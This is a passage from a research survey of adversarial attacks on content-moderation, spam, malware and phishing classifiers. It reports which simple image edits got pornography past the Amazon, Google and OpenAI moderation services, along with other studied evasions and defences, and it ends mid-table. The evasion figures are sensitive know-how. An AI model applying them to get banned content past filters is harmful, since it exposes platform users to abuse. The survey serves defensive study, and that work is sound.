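To compare the three services, the researchers drew 1,000 images from a large collection of pornography. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no decision. The researchers counted an image as flagged by Amazon's service if it returned any moderation label, and by Google's if it rated any category as likely or very likely. They then altered only the images that a service had flagged, and the paper reports the percentage of those that passed. The table converts these percentages into numbers of images.

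| Of 1,000 pornographic images | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged unaltered | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Still flagged in greyscale | 945 | 974 | 874 |
| Still flagged with colours swapped | 932 | 977 | 900 |
| Still flagged as a negative | 539 | 923 | 838 |
| Still flagged with black and white specks | 524 | 673 | 635 |

For the last row, the researchers had to limit the number of specks, since enough of them will erase any picture. They used MS-SSIM, which measures how much of an image's structure survives and gives identical images a score of 1. For each image, they took the strongest version that still scored at least 0.6. An image with a score of 0.6 is visibly damaged, and people might not find every such image clear, so some of the images that passed may not count as evasions.

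The negatives keep all the detail of the original images, so they raise no such doubt. Amazon's service missed 44% of the negatives whose originals it had flagged, compared with 6% for Google's and 8% for OpenAI's. Amazon's service returned no labels for the negatives it missed, so a customer could not have caught them by acting on more of its labels.

Converting images to greyscale seems to evade moderation less often than it did in 2019, when Li and colleagues used it to get 11% of flagged pornographic images past Amazon's service and 4% past Google's. In 2026 the figures were 1.8% and 1.1%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies used different images and different rules for counting a success, and the 2019 percentages represent only about nine and four images.

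OpenAI's service is free within its usage limits, so the researchers could test it on more material. They used the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, a collection of images for testing safety classifiers. Hateful Memes, from Meta, pairs pictures with text, and the combination can be hateful. The table shows the share of flagged images that passed after each fixed edit.

| Collection | Flagged unaltered | Greyscale | Colours swapped | Negative |
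|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic images | 912 of 1,000 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 704 of 3,010 | 16.3% | 16.9% | 34.7% |
| Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 13.6% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The low numbers of flagged images in the last two rows are not detection rates, because UnsafeBench includes images that its creators labelled safe and OpenAI's service checks only text for hate and harassment. A hateful meme that shows no sex, violence or self-harm can therefore pass unedited if a platform submits it only as an image.

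It is less clear why the same edits worked so much better on UnsafeBench than on pornography. The pornographic images are fairly uniform, and many of the UnsafeBench images may have originally scored only just above the threshold, so a small drop in score would be enough to get them past the service. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get through and violent ones were generally the hardest.

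Alecci and colleagues also increased the strength of each adjustable edit to see when OpenAI's decision would change. At some strength, one kind of noise got all 912 flagged pornographic images past moderation, and specks got 99.6% past. The two kinds of blur succeeded with 86% and 89%. This part of the study set no limit on how much an edit could damage an image, so some of the images may have been useless to a sender. For many images, however, noise changed the decision well below the maximum strength, with a median of around 40% of the range tested.

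The researchers conclude that using a general model behind an API is not enough to make a moderation service secure. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show whether general models are better or worse than specialised classifiers, because nobody outside Amazon and Google knows which kind those companies use. On pornography, the one service known to use a general model was neither consistently the best nor consistently the worst.

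Someone who can run software can evade detectors more effectively than by adding noise. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) started with ten explicit images that two commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged with average confidences of 99.5% and 98.4%. They made ten altered versions of each image by transfer, adding faint perturbations computed on open models. Neither detector flagged any of the 100 altered images, and both rated them neutral with an average confidence above 90%.

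Ten originals are a small sample, and the 100 variants of them are not independent tests. Zhang and colleagues also did not try these images on the three larger services. The confidence scores are still informative because the altered images scored well below the threshold, so lowering it a little would not have caught them.

A file can also mislead a service without changing its model's judgement. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that six commercial services missed all 100 sexual images in a test with high-dynamic-range files. A major social media platform has confirmed the flaw.

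### What platform compression does to an attack

Researchers usually send a file straight to an API, but a social network may shrink and recompress a photo before anyone sees it. JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, which is where a faint perturbation lies. Li and colleagues found that saving their images as JPEGs weakened the attacks somewhat, so they used PNG, which preserves every pixel exactly. Subtle changes may therefore succeed less often on a site that converts uploads to JPEG than they did in the study.

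Compression should affect coarse edits much less. A greyscale photo stays grey after compression, and a box or a grid keeps its shape. Yuan and colleagues provide some practical evidence of this, because they downloaded their images from live sites. The altered images had already been through whatever processing those sites applied, and many still got past the detectors.

For computed perturbations, the most detailed evidence comes from detectors meant to distinguish AI-generated images from real photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) attacked four such detectors with 1,500 images, half real and half generated. They then imitated, at two levels, the processing that platforms apply to uploads. Moderate processing shrank each image to 75% of its size and compressed it as a JPEG. Heavy processing shrank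 it to half its size, compressed it much more, and added blur and noise, as might happen to a picture shared many times.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to score real images higher than generated ones. The table gives averages over the four detectors.

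| Attack | No processing | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 80.1% | 66.6% |
| Computed on one other detector | 48.8% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Computed on the three other detectors | 0.1% | 16.4% | 50.0% |
| The same, with random resizing during the computation | 0.0% | 1.5% | 28.2% |
| One perturbation for all images | 7.6% | 41.0% | 52.8% |
| Computed from queries to the target | 73.8% | 65.7% | 57.1% |

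Moderate processing partly undid the perturbations in the second row and was much more effective against the single perturbation in the fifth. It had almost no effect on the attack in the fourth row. The attacker in that attack resizes the image at random while computing the perturbation, which favours changes that do not depend on exact pixel positions and so also survive the platform's resizing.

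Compression also makes detectors less accurate when there is no attack. Heavy processing alone reduced the average from 87.5% to 66.6%, much as JPEG compression had made Facebook's detector miss most faces in 2016. A platform that compresses images before classifying them may therefore remove some perturbations but lose accuracy on unaltered uploads. With the queries in the last row, the detectors did worse after processing because the loss of image quality outweighed any weakening of the attack.

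There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a social network. The researchers simulated the processing, because uploading thousands of such images to live platforms would have broken the platforms' terms. They also perturbed real photographs to look generated, as well as generated ones to look real. Someone who only wants to pass off a fake would leave real photographs alone, and the detectors might then do better than in the table.

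Mavali and colleagues also tried the strongest attack on HIVE, a commercial detector, with 200 images. HIVE's average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. If the operator accepted false alarms on 5% of real photos, HIVE caught 30% of generated images, down from 99%. HIVE's developers confirmed the results. The study gives no figures for HIVE on compressed images.

In one of the two collections used to test HIVE, the attack mostly caused false alarms. At the larger perturbation size, HIVE still correctly identified 82.0% of the fakes but only 69.4% of the real photos. The researchers suspect that strong noise in these high-resolution pictures resembled the traces left by image generation.

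### From an API to a whole platform

For a small forum that removes whatever OpenAI's free service flags and does nothing else, the pass rates from 2026 are a fair guide to what would stay up, apart from any effect of resizing. They are a poorer guide for large platforms. Meta has its own classifiers, which the commercial tests don't directly measure. Even a platform that buys a commercial service can combine it with reviewers, user reports, media matching and information about the account that uploaded the image.

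The choice of threshold alone can change the result. In the 2026 test, an image that Google rated as likely to be explicit passed if its rating fell to "possible". A platform that sends all images rated "possible" to reviewers could still catch it. Li and colleagues had a similar issue with Alibaba, which offers manual review for suspicious images, and left those images out of their test.

Suppose 1,000 people upload pornographic photos with specks to a platform that uses Google's service. In the 2026 test, 312 of the 985 flagged photos passed after this edit. If half of those 312 were rated "possible" and sent to reviewers who removed them, 156 would remain. If user reports then led to the removal of two thirds of the rest, 52 would still be up. The half and the two thirds are invented, and platforms do not publish the real proportions. With other proportions, the final figure could be anywhere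 from almost none to nearly all of the 312.

User reports are the least certain part of such a calculation because they depend on the audience. Someone who unexpectedly sees a nude photo in a family group may well report it, but people who joined a group to see such photos probably will not. None of the people who watched the Christchurch attack live reported it during the broadcast.

Platforms have information about accounts that image services lack. Yuan and colleagues traced the altered advertisements to 3,080 accounts on Baidu Tieba and 472 on Sina Weibo. One campaign used 1,325 images to promote a handful of sexual apps. A platform could connect many of those posts through the apps and contact details they shared, even if its classifier missed every image. But the advertisers could also get around account checks by using hijacked accounts. Of the 3,552 accounts, 1,676 had been hijacked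 from legitimate users, and an account with years of normal activity is less likely to look suspicious than a new one.

In their 2016 study of face detection, Wilber and colleagues tested Facebook's live classifier without the checks that an ordinary user would have faced. They could upload 19,000 images because Facebook exempts developers' test accounts from its spam blocking and its search for fake accounts.

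API tests can also make evasion look harder than it is. Alecci and colleagues count each edit separately, but a sender whose photographic negative is flagged can try greyscale or specks next. If different images pass under different edits, the share that passes under at least one of the seven must be higher than any single figure in their tables. A sender who knows which service a platform uses can also test an image there first, where a flagged query has almost no consequences, and upload only a version that passes.

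Outsiders have no good way to measure how these parts work together. Uploading large numbers of banned images to a live platform breaks its rules, and researchers cannot tell which check removed an image. A platform could test this itself by posting altered images from ordinary-looking accounts, hiding them from other users, and recording which check caught each one. The test would still leave out user reports, since other users would not see the images. No platform appears to have published such a test.

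## Evasion of spam, phishing and malware filters

People who send spam, phishing pages or malware have less freedom to alter their material than people who post banned pictures, because an altered program must still run and an altered email must still persuade its reader to click a link or enter a password. But senders can add material the victim never notices, such as text far below the message or code that never runs. Many successful attacks on filters work this way.

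### Innocent words in spam

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all learning methods assumed that the data would not change in response to the classifier. Spammers change their messages to get past a filter, so it can get worse quickly once it is in use, and at the time the only remedy was to keep rebuilding it by hand. The researchers treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer.

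Spammers can evade a naive Bayes filter, a simple and once very common type, by adding words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The filter starts with the odds that a message is spam and, for each word, multiplies them by the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose a message has odds of 1,000 to 1 and the filter blocks anything above 1 to 1. Adding a word that is four times as common in legitimate mail cuts the odds to 250 to 1. Adding five such words divides the original odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which brings them below the threshold, so the message gets through without any change to its offer.

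The filter's designer can anticipate this move. If adding those five words is the easiest way past the filter, a message with all five that scores just under 1 to 1 is suspicious, because an ordinary letter with the same words would usually score far lower. Dalvi and colleagues computed the best filter against a spammer using the best strategy, and in their spam experiments it could greatly outperform a filter trained in the usual way. However, they assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, and few real spammers do.

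Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied spammers who know less about the filter. A passive attacker adds words without feedback, while an active one sends test messages to learn which words help. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek showed that adding random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter. A word like "the" is about as common in spam as in other mail, so its factor is close to 1, and random words may raise the odds of a spam verdict as easily as lower them. Random changes to the 10,000-pixel image nearly cancelled out for the same reason.

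The words most useful to a spam filter may be ones that a spammer cannot guess. Virus Bulletin describes a proposal, from research on poisoned filters, to treat common words as neutral and trust only words that an outsider is unlikely to connect with the recipient. For example, a spammer who does not know that the recipient restores pianos will not think of adding "soundboard" to a message.

### Programs that still have to run

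A spammer can add almost any word to an email, but a malware writer who wants to add one feature to a program usually has to add others with it. A new function call, for example, needs valid inputs and the code that prepares them. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original list of features and d the change the attacker wants, the working program has the features

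x + d + η,

where η stands for the side effects. The attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, and it can move the score either way.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any total above 0. A malicious app scores 3, so its author adds a type of settings screen that is common in harmless apps and has a weight of −2. The screen's code also contains a web address worth +0.5 and a standard component worth −0.3, so the score falls to 1.2 instead of 1. The author needs to add more code from harmless apps to avoid being flagged.

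Pierazzi and colleagues show that if no allowed change to the features gets past the classifier, no working program will either. But a change to the features that does get past it may not be achievable in a working program, because of the inverse feature-mapping problem. This is much less of a problem for images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently.

They then tested whether working programs could evade detection in practice, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Their software copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure the added code never ran. The malicious code stayed unchanged, and the additions looked plausible because they came from real apps. Early trials had added so many permissions that the apps might have looked suspicious, so the researchers limited how many could be added.

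One attack targeted DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which components an app contains, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary version caught 5,330 before any alteration and the hardened version caught 4,108. The attack then altered every caught app so that it got past the classifier, not counting apps on which the attack's code-copying software crashed. Each alteration took a few minutes on average. At these settings, the hardened version caught fewer unaltered apps and prevented none of the evasions, although it forced the attacker to add more features.

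The attacker in this test knew everything about the classifier. The researchers checked only that the altered apps installed and started, though the unchanged malicious code should still have worked. DREBIN inspects an app without running it. A detector that monitored the running app should have recorded the same behaviour before and after the attack, since the added code did nothing.

### Cylance's malware detector

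In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported a similar weakness in a commercial product, Cylance's antivirus software. The software, which used a neural network, seemed to give special treatment to files associated with a particular video game. The researchers appended strings of text from the game to known malware and, according to SecurityWeek, claimed that over 83% of 384 malicious files evaded detection.

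CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, but notes that Cylance's own tests produced 50%. The difference matters little in practice, because even at 50% an attacker with two unrelated pieces of malware could expect to get one through without rewriting either. The centre, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that unsophisticated attackers could use the method.

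Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first giving Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, a chance to release a patch. Cylance disputed that the method was a universal bypass. In a statement reproduced in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* (2019), the company said the technique got past one of its anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

Cylance began distributing a fix automatically on 21 July. The fix added checks to the software that extracts features, so that manipulated features would not affect the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company considered the flaw fully fixed.

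The CERT Coordination Center was less confident in the patch. It expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". Ashkenazy, one of the Skylight researchers, told TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that a real solution would require relying much less on strings, then retraining and validating the model. By contrast, an older antivirus product needs only a new signature, a stored pattern that identifies one piece of malware.

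The centre based its doubts mainly on attacks against image classifiers and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder. The Android experiment, published that November, suggests that file structure makes such attacks harder but does not prevent them, although DREBIN is a much simpler model than Cylance's.

### Proofpoint's spam scores

Proofpoint Email Protection was vulnerable because it wrote its spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, explains that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier, and use it to write emails that would score better. This resembles the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, but uses scores instead of labels.

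Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an intermediate score that the product did not directly use to block spam, and the engine that computed it did not detect malware. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a newer engine that scored mail separately for each recipient.

Scoring each person separately is a more convincing defence than updating the model often. A substitute trained on one person's scores should predict another's less well, just as a spammer cannot guess the words that distinguish one recipient's mail. Frequent updates are less reassuring because the digit experiments showed that a substitute can be quite inaccurate and still work.

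Proofpoint listed all versions of Email Protection as affected but offered configuration advice rather than a patch. Customers could prevent messages to invalid addresses from producing bounce messages that contained the scores, or remove the scores from headers altogether. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint says how many crafted emails got through, so it is hard to know how much a spammer would have gained.

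### Phishing pages and the people they have to fool

A phishing page imitates a trusted company's website to collect passwords or payment details, and many detectors look for this resemblance. A fake PayPal page that looks more like the real one will deceive more customers, but it will also be easier for these detectors to recognise.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a phishing detector at a company they call Sigma. The detector compares each page with stored pages from known brands. A page identical to a brand's own passes. For any other page, the detector calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates a brand. It classifies pages with high scores as phishing and pages with low scores as harmless, and sends the rest to a queue for security staff.

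Sigma gave the researchers hundreds of screenshots from the middle group, all of which its staff had confirmed as phishing. Most were crude. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. A count of pages that get past a detector therefore includes some of little use to the attacker.

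*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined how such pages get through, with data from a security company's phishing detector that also used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, a problem that Facebook's classifiers also had with the Christchurch broadcast. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted.

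They then looked more closely at a small number of the remaining pages. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages that evaded detection. The methods they found needed few resources and had been around for decades. Draganovic and colleagues add that people can easily recognise some of these changes. Such methods can work by removing what the detector relies on. For instance, a page with no logo can defeat a detector that identifies brands by their logos.

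A 2021 contest also showed that attackers can evade phishing detectors without using gradients. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven models by changing the pages' source code but not their appearance in a browser. The winning team used 320 queries, fewer than five for each of the 70 combinations of page and model. The third-place team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

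Those numbers are far below the thousands of queries that many automated attacks on image classifiers need, but the tasks are very different. The contestants could rewrite source code that no visitor sees, whereas the image attacks had to find a small change in the picture itself. Query counts also leave out people's time. The winning team submitted its solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken longer to develop.

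### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The phishing pages and the contest support the view that real attackers rarely use the gradient-based methods that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave a cost in money.

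Real systems contain much more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a researcher at Meta, describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is not immediate and depends on several layers, so a spammer who could compute a perfect perturbation for the last model would still have to get past the other layers, and might not learn that a model had seen the message.

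The argument that gradient attacks are impractical is strongest for network intrusion detection, where software examines traffic for signs of an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers cannot see these models' gradients, that the systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries, and that traffic features depend on one another. For example, a connection might send 10 packets containing 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 per packet. A gradient attack might raise the average to 900 without changing the other two numbers, but no real traffic could have that combination of values. The paper considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical attacks.

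*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view and criticises earlier studies for ignoring how models change over time. A perturbation fitted to one version of a model may no longer work on the next.

The success of simple methods does not rule out that some attackers use stronger ones. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They concede on their poster that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic research on adversarial examples. Investigators cannot tell from an altered page how its maker chose the alteration, since a missing logo could be a lucky guess or the result of a long search on a substitute model.

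The phishing sample could also have missed the most successful attacks. It contained pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have excluded pages that the detector confidently scored as harmless. Biggio and colleagues had advised attackers to aim for such scores. Pages that achieved them through simple changes would be missing too, so the sample cannot show which method is more common among the pages that nobody checked.

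Incident databases have a similar gap, because somebody has to notice an evasion and report its cause. A victim who finds malware on a computer has little reason to investigate whether its author used a gradient. The absence of gradient attacks from these databases is still some evidence that such attacks are rare, particularly after so many years of research.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) approaches the objection differently. Its attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tests the candidate changes. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search but choose candidates at random. If so, gradients save effort but don't create the weakness, and a gradient attack can reveal flaws that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

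Attackers' preference for easy methods probably explains most of what researchers have seen. An attacker who can get a page through by removing a logo gains nothing from training a substitute model. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes a comment that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. If filters stopped the easy methods, gradient attacks might become worthwhile, and evidence gathered while the easy methods still work cannot rule that out.

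The record suggests that companies should defend against easy, common tricks first. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence has value even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A researcher measuring how robust a model is still needs to test it against the strongest available attack.

### Phishing in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence from working email systems mostly concerns tricks that don't require access to a model. Gannon (2025), in *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, reports that many evasion methods come built into the kits that criminals buy, and that customising the content embedded in an email is among the most common. A buyer can use these built-in methods without knowing anything about classifiers. Gannon works for Cofense, which sells protection against phishing, but the report describes tools in actual use.

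*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The researchers had to build software to overcome cloaking, in which a site shows harmless content to a security scanner and the phishing page to its intended victim. A classifier may therefore correctly label the content it receives and still miss the phishing page. The study includes only messages that recipients recognised and reported, so the most convincing ones are probably missing.

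*I can’t recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, investigates how delays in displaying a page can defeat detectors that judge it by its appearance. This is research rather than an incident, but the delays again affect what reaches the model, not its parameters.

A classifier can also keep old weaknesses after an update. Google's phishing detector checks pages with two classifiers. Miao et al. (2023) found that an evasion technique published against an earlier version still worked on one of them, but an attacker would also have had to fool the other. PromptRiskDB reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which phishing websites evaded a machine-learning detector but other parts of the same system caught them.

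## Making the model itself harder to fool

Developers try to make a classifier harder to fool by training it on edited copies of ordinary examples, training it against an attacker who looks for the most damaging change (adversarial training), or having it vote over many noisy copies of each input. Training on edited copies is the obvious response to the dots, grids and re-filmed videos of 2019. Researchers have measured adversarial training far more thoroughly, and voting over noisy copies comes with a proof of robustness, but most of the work on these two methods concerns changes too faint for people to notice.

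### Training on edited copies

A developer who expects users to draw on photos can draw on the training photos first. Software takes a labelled image, applies a randomly chosen edit, keeps the label and trains the model on the result. The model then sees the same kind of photo plain, cropped, in greyscale and under text, and has to rely on whatever these versions share. If T is a random edit, L the loss and θ the model's parameters, training looks for the θ that minimises

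the average of L(T(x), y; θ) over examples (x, y) and edits T.

The label of a training image must still be correct after the image is edited. If a sticker covered an entire nude picture and the label stayed "nude", the model would only learn to classify stickers as nudity.

Facebook's tool for this is AugLy, the library that Joanna Bitton of the AI Red Team wrote. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) describes more than 100 edits to images, video, audio and text, modelled on what people do to content online. The three established image libraries that the paper compares with AugLy could crop, rotate and recolour a picture, but none could lay text or an emoji over it or place it inside a screenshot of a social network. Papakipos and Bitton warn that a user could get a harmful image past a filter by adding a single emoji if its developers had not prepared it for such edits. Developers had already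 used AugLy to train SimSearchNet, a model that detects copies of images. Media matching does the same job, so this training should also help it catch altered copies of known banned pictures.

Papakipos and Bitton applied AugLy's edits to 250 ImageNet photos and measured how much accuracy three trained networks lost. The edits were very noticeable but left the content recognisable. VGG16 and ResNet-152, trained on only a few kinds of edit, lost accuracy on nearly every AugLy edit. EfficientNet-L2, trained on a much wider range, withstood most edits but did badly on blur and random noise.

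Papakipos and Bitton conclude that retraining on edited data is an effective defence, but they did not retrain anything, and the three networks differ in much more than their training edits. A cleaner test would train one network twice, with and without the edits. EfficientNet's results across different edits are better evidence. It coped with overlays after training on photos with black rectangles over them, and was hurt most by blur and noise, which its training had not included. A generally better network would not obviously fail on those edits in particular.

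If protection depends on which edits were used in training, the developer has to anticipate the edits users will make. AugLy has 34 image edits, which gives 1,122 ordered pairs and 35,904 ordered triples, even with each edit at a single strength. Random sampling can cover many of these combinations, but an average can hide a serious gap. If a filter catches 99% of photos under 33 of the edits and 10% under the last one, its average is still 96.4%. Users who copy whatever works will soon all be using that last edit.

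### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the average over edits with the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over d in Ω of L(x + d, y; θ) ].

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The minimum outside represents the developer's search for parameters that keep even this loss low. Training alternates between the two searches.

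1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the model's current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model afresh.

The attack has to run again after each adjustment to the model, because the adjustment changes which perturbations work. If the loss were small for every allowed d, no allowed change could fool the model on those images. But PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the training doesn't guarantee this.

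Mądry and colleagues also found that a network has to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify only ordinary images, presumably because the boundary between categories becomes more complicated. Their CIFAR-10 network classified about 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack, and more than 64% when the attacker had to transfer perturbations from another model. Someone attacking a platform is closer to the second situation.

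Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per training step as normal training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Larger models and more data increase the computation further. The team's best model learned from 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that computation still limits adversarial training on large datasets, and it cut the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments.

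**Accuracy on ordinary images.** Researchers usually compare robust models with each other, which hides how much accuracy they lose on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robustness, with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model on each of RobustBench's four lists. CIFAR-100 has photos like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories. The last column gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, across all robust models on the list, each compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

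| Images and allowed change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered | Average loss, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

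An ordinary network on the leaderboard got 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right but none of the attacked ones, so 75.3% under attack is a large gain. But the attack still fools the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on about a fifth of the images they otherwise get right. Progress may have slowed, since the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The losses in the last column are approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel could not find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design and used that of a closely related one. The rankings are also weaker evidence about training methods than they seem, because the entries differ in design, training budget and use of synthetic data, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out.

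To test whether more computing power would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, then extrapolated from a curve fitted to the results. The curve flattens near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what their best model used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

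They then showed people altered images that had fooled their best model, which got 74% right under attack. People also seemed to level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images, including one of a horse, no longer looked like their label. The study was small, but it exposes a flaw in the benchmark. An altered image counts as an evasion only if its correct label stays the same, and a limit of 8 brightness levels does not ensure that in such tiny pictures. A model that disagrees with the old label on those images may be right.

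The more serious problem for a moderation filter is that the allowed set leaves out nearly everything people did on Facebook. A white dot on dark skin, for example, changes some pixels by far more than 8 levels. A developer can, in principle, add other changes to Ω. The software could try 20 AugLy edits on each photo and train only on the edited copy with the highest loss. If greyscale gives a loss of 0.2, an emoji 0.4 and a grid 1.5, it would train on the grid, whereas random editing would use greyscale as often as the grid. This method still covers only the edits on the list, and the extra runs take time.

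### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Randomized smoothing can rule that out for sufficiently small changes to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a new one, g. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

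A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one. If nearly all the copies got the same answer before, a majority must still get it afterwards. Cohen and colleagues calculated exactly how far the cloud can move. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning answer to a noisy copy. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

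R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.5 it is 0, for p = 0.84 about 1, and for p = 0.99 about 2.33. (If f has more than two categories and the runner-up is known to be rare, a slightly more general formula gives a larger radius.)

The proof looks for the worst classifier f that is consistent with p. This turns out to be one that divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, since every bit of movement then brings the cloud closer to the boundary. Moving the cloud by a distance r uses up r/σ standard deviations, so the winning answer's probability falls from p to no less than

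Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The answer keeps its majority while this is above one half, which means while r is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. A perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the winning answer's share from 99% to about 91%, and one of size 1 can lower it to about 63%. The guarantee ends at 1.16. A change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels, as in the linear example, has an L2 size of exactly 1, so it falls within the radius.

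**An overlay is far outside the certified radius.** A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. If a sticker or grid changes 5% of them by 0.5 each, its L2 size is 0.5 × √7,526, or about 43. That is 37 times the certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate can't be used to predict whether the overlay will work. A change within that radius can alter at most five values by 0.5 each, fewer than the six values in two pixels.

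More noise would not help enough. Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies. With that many copies, the radius can be at most about four times σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same answer. A radius of 43 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation about 11 times the full brightness range, which would make any picture unrecognizable.

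Noise also reduces accuracy within the range where the method works. For each radius, the table shows their ImageNet results at the best noise level they tried. An image is certified if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and the label provably stays the same within the radius.

| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified images | Noise σ |
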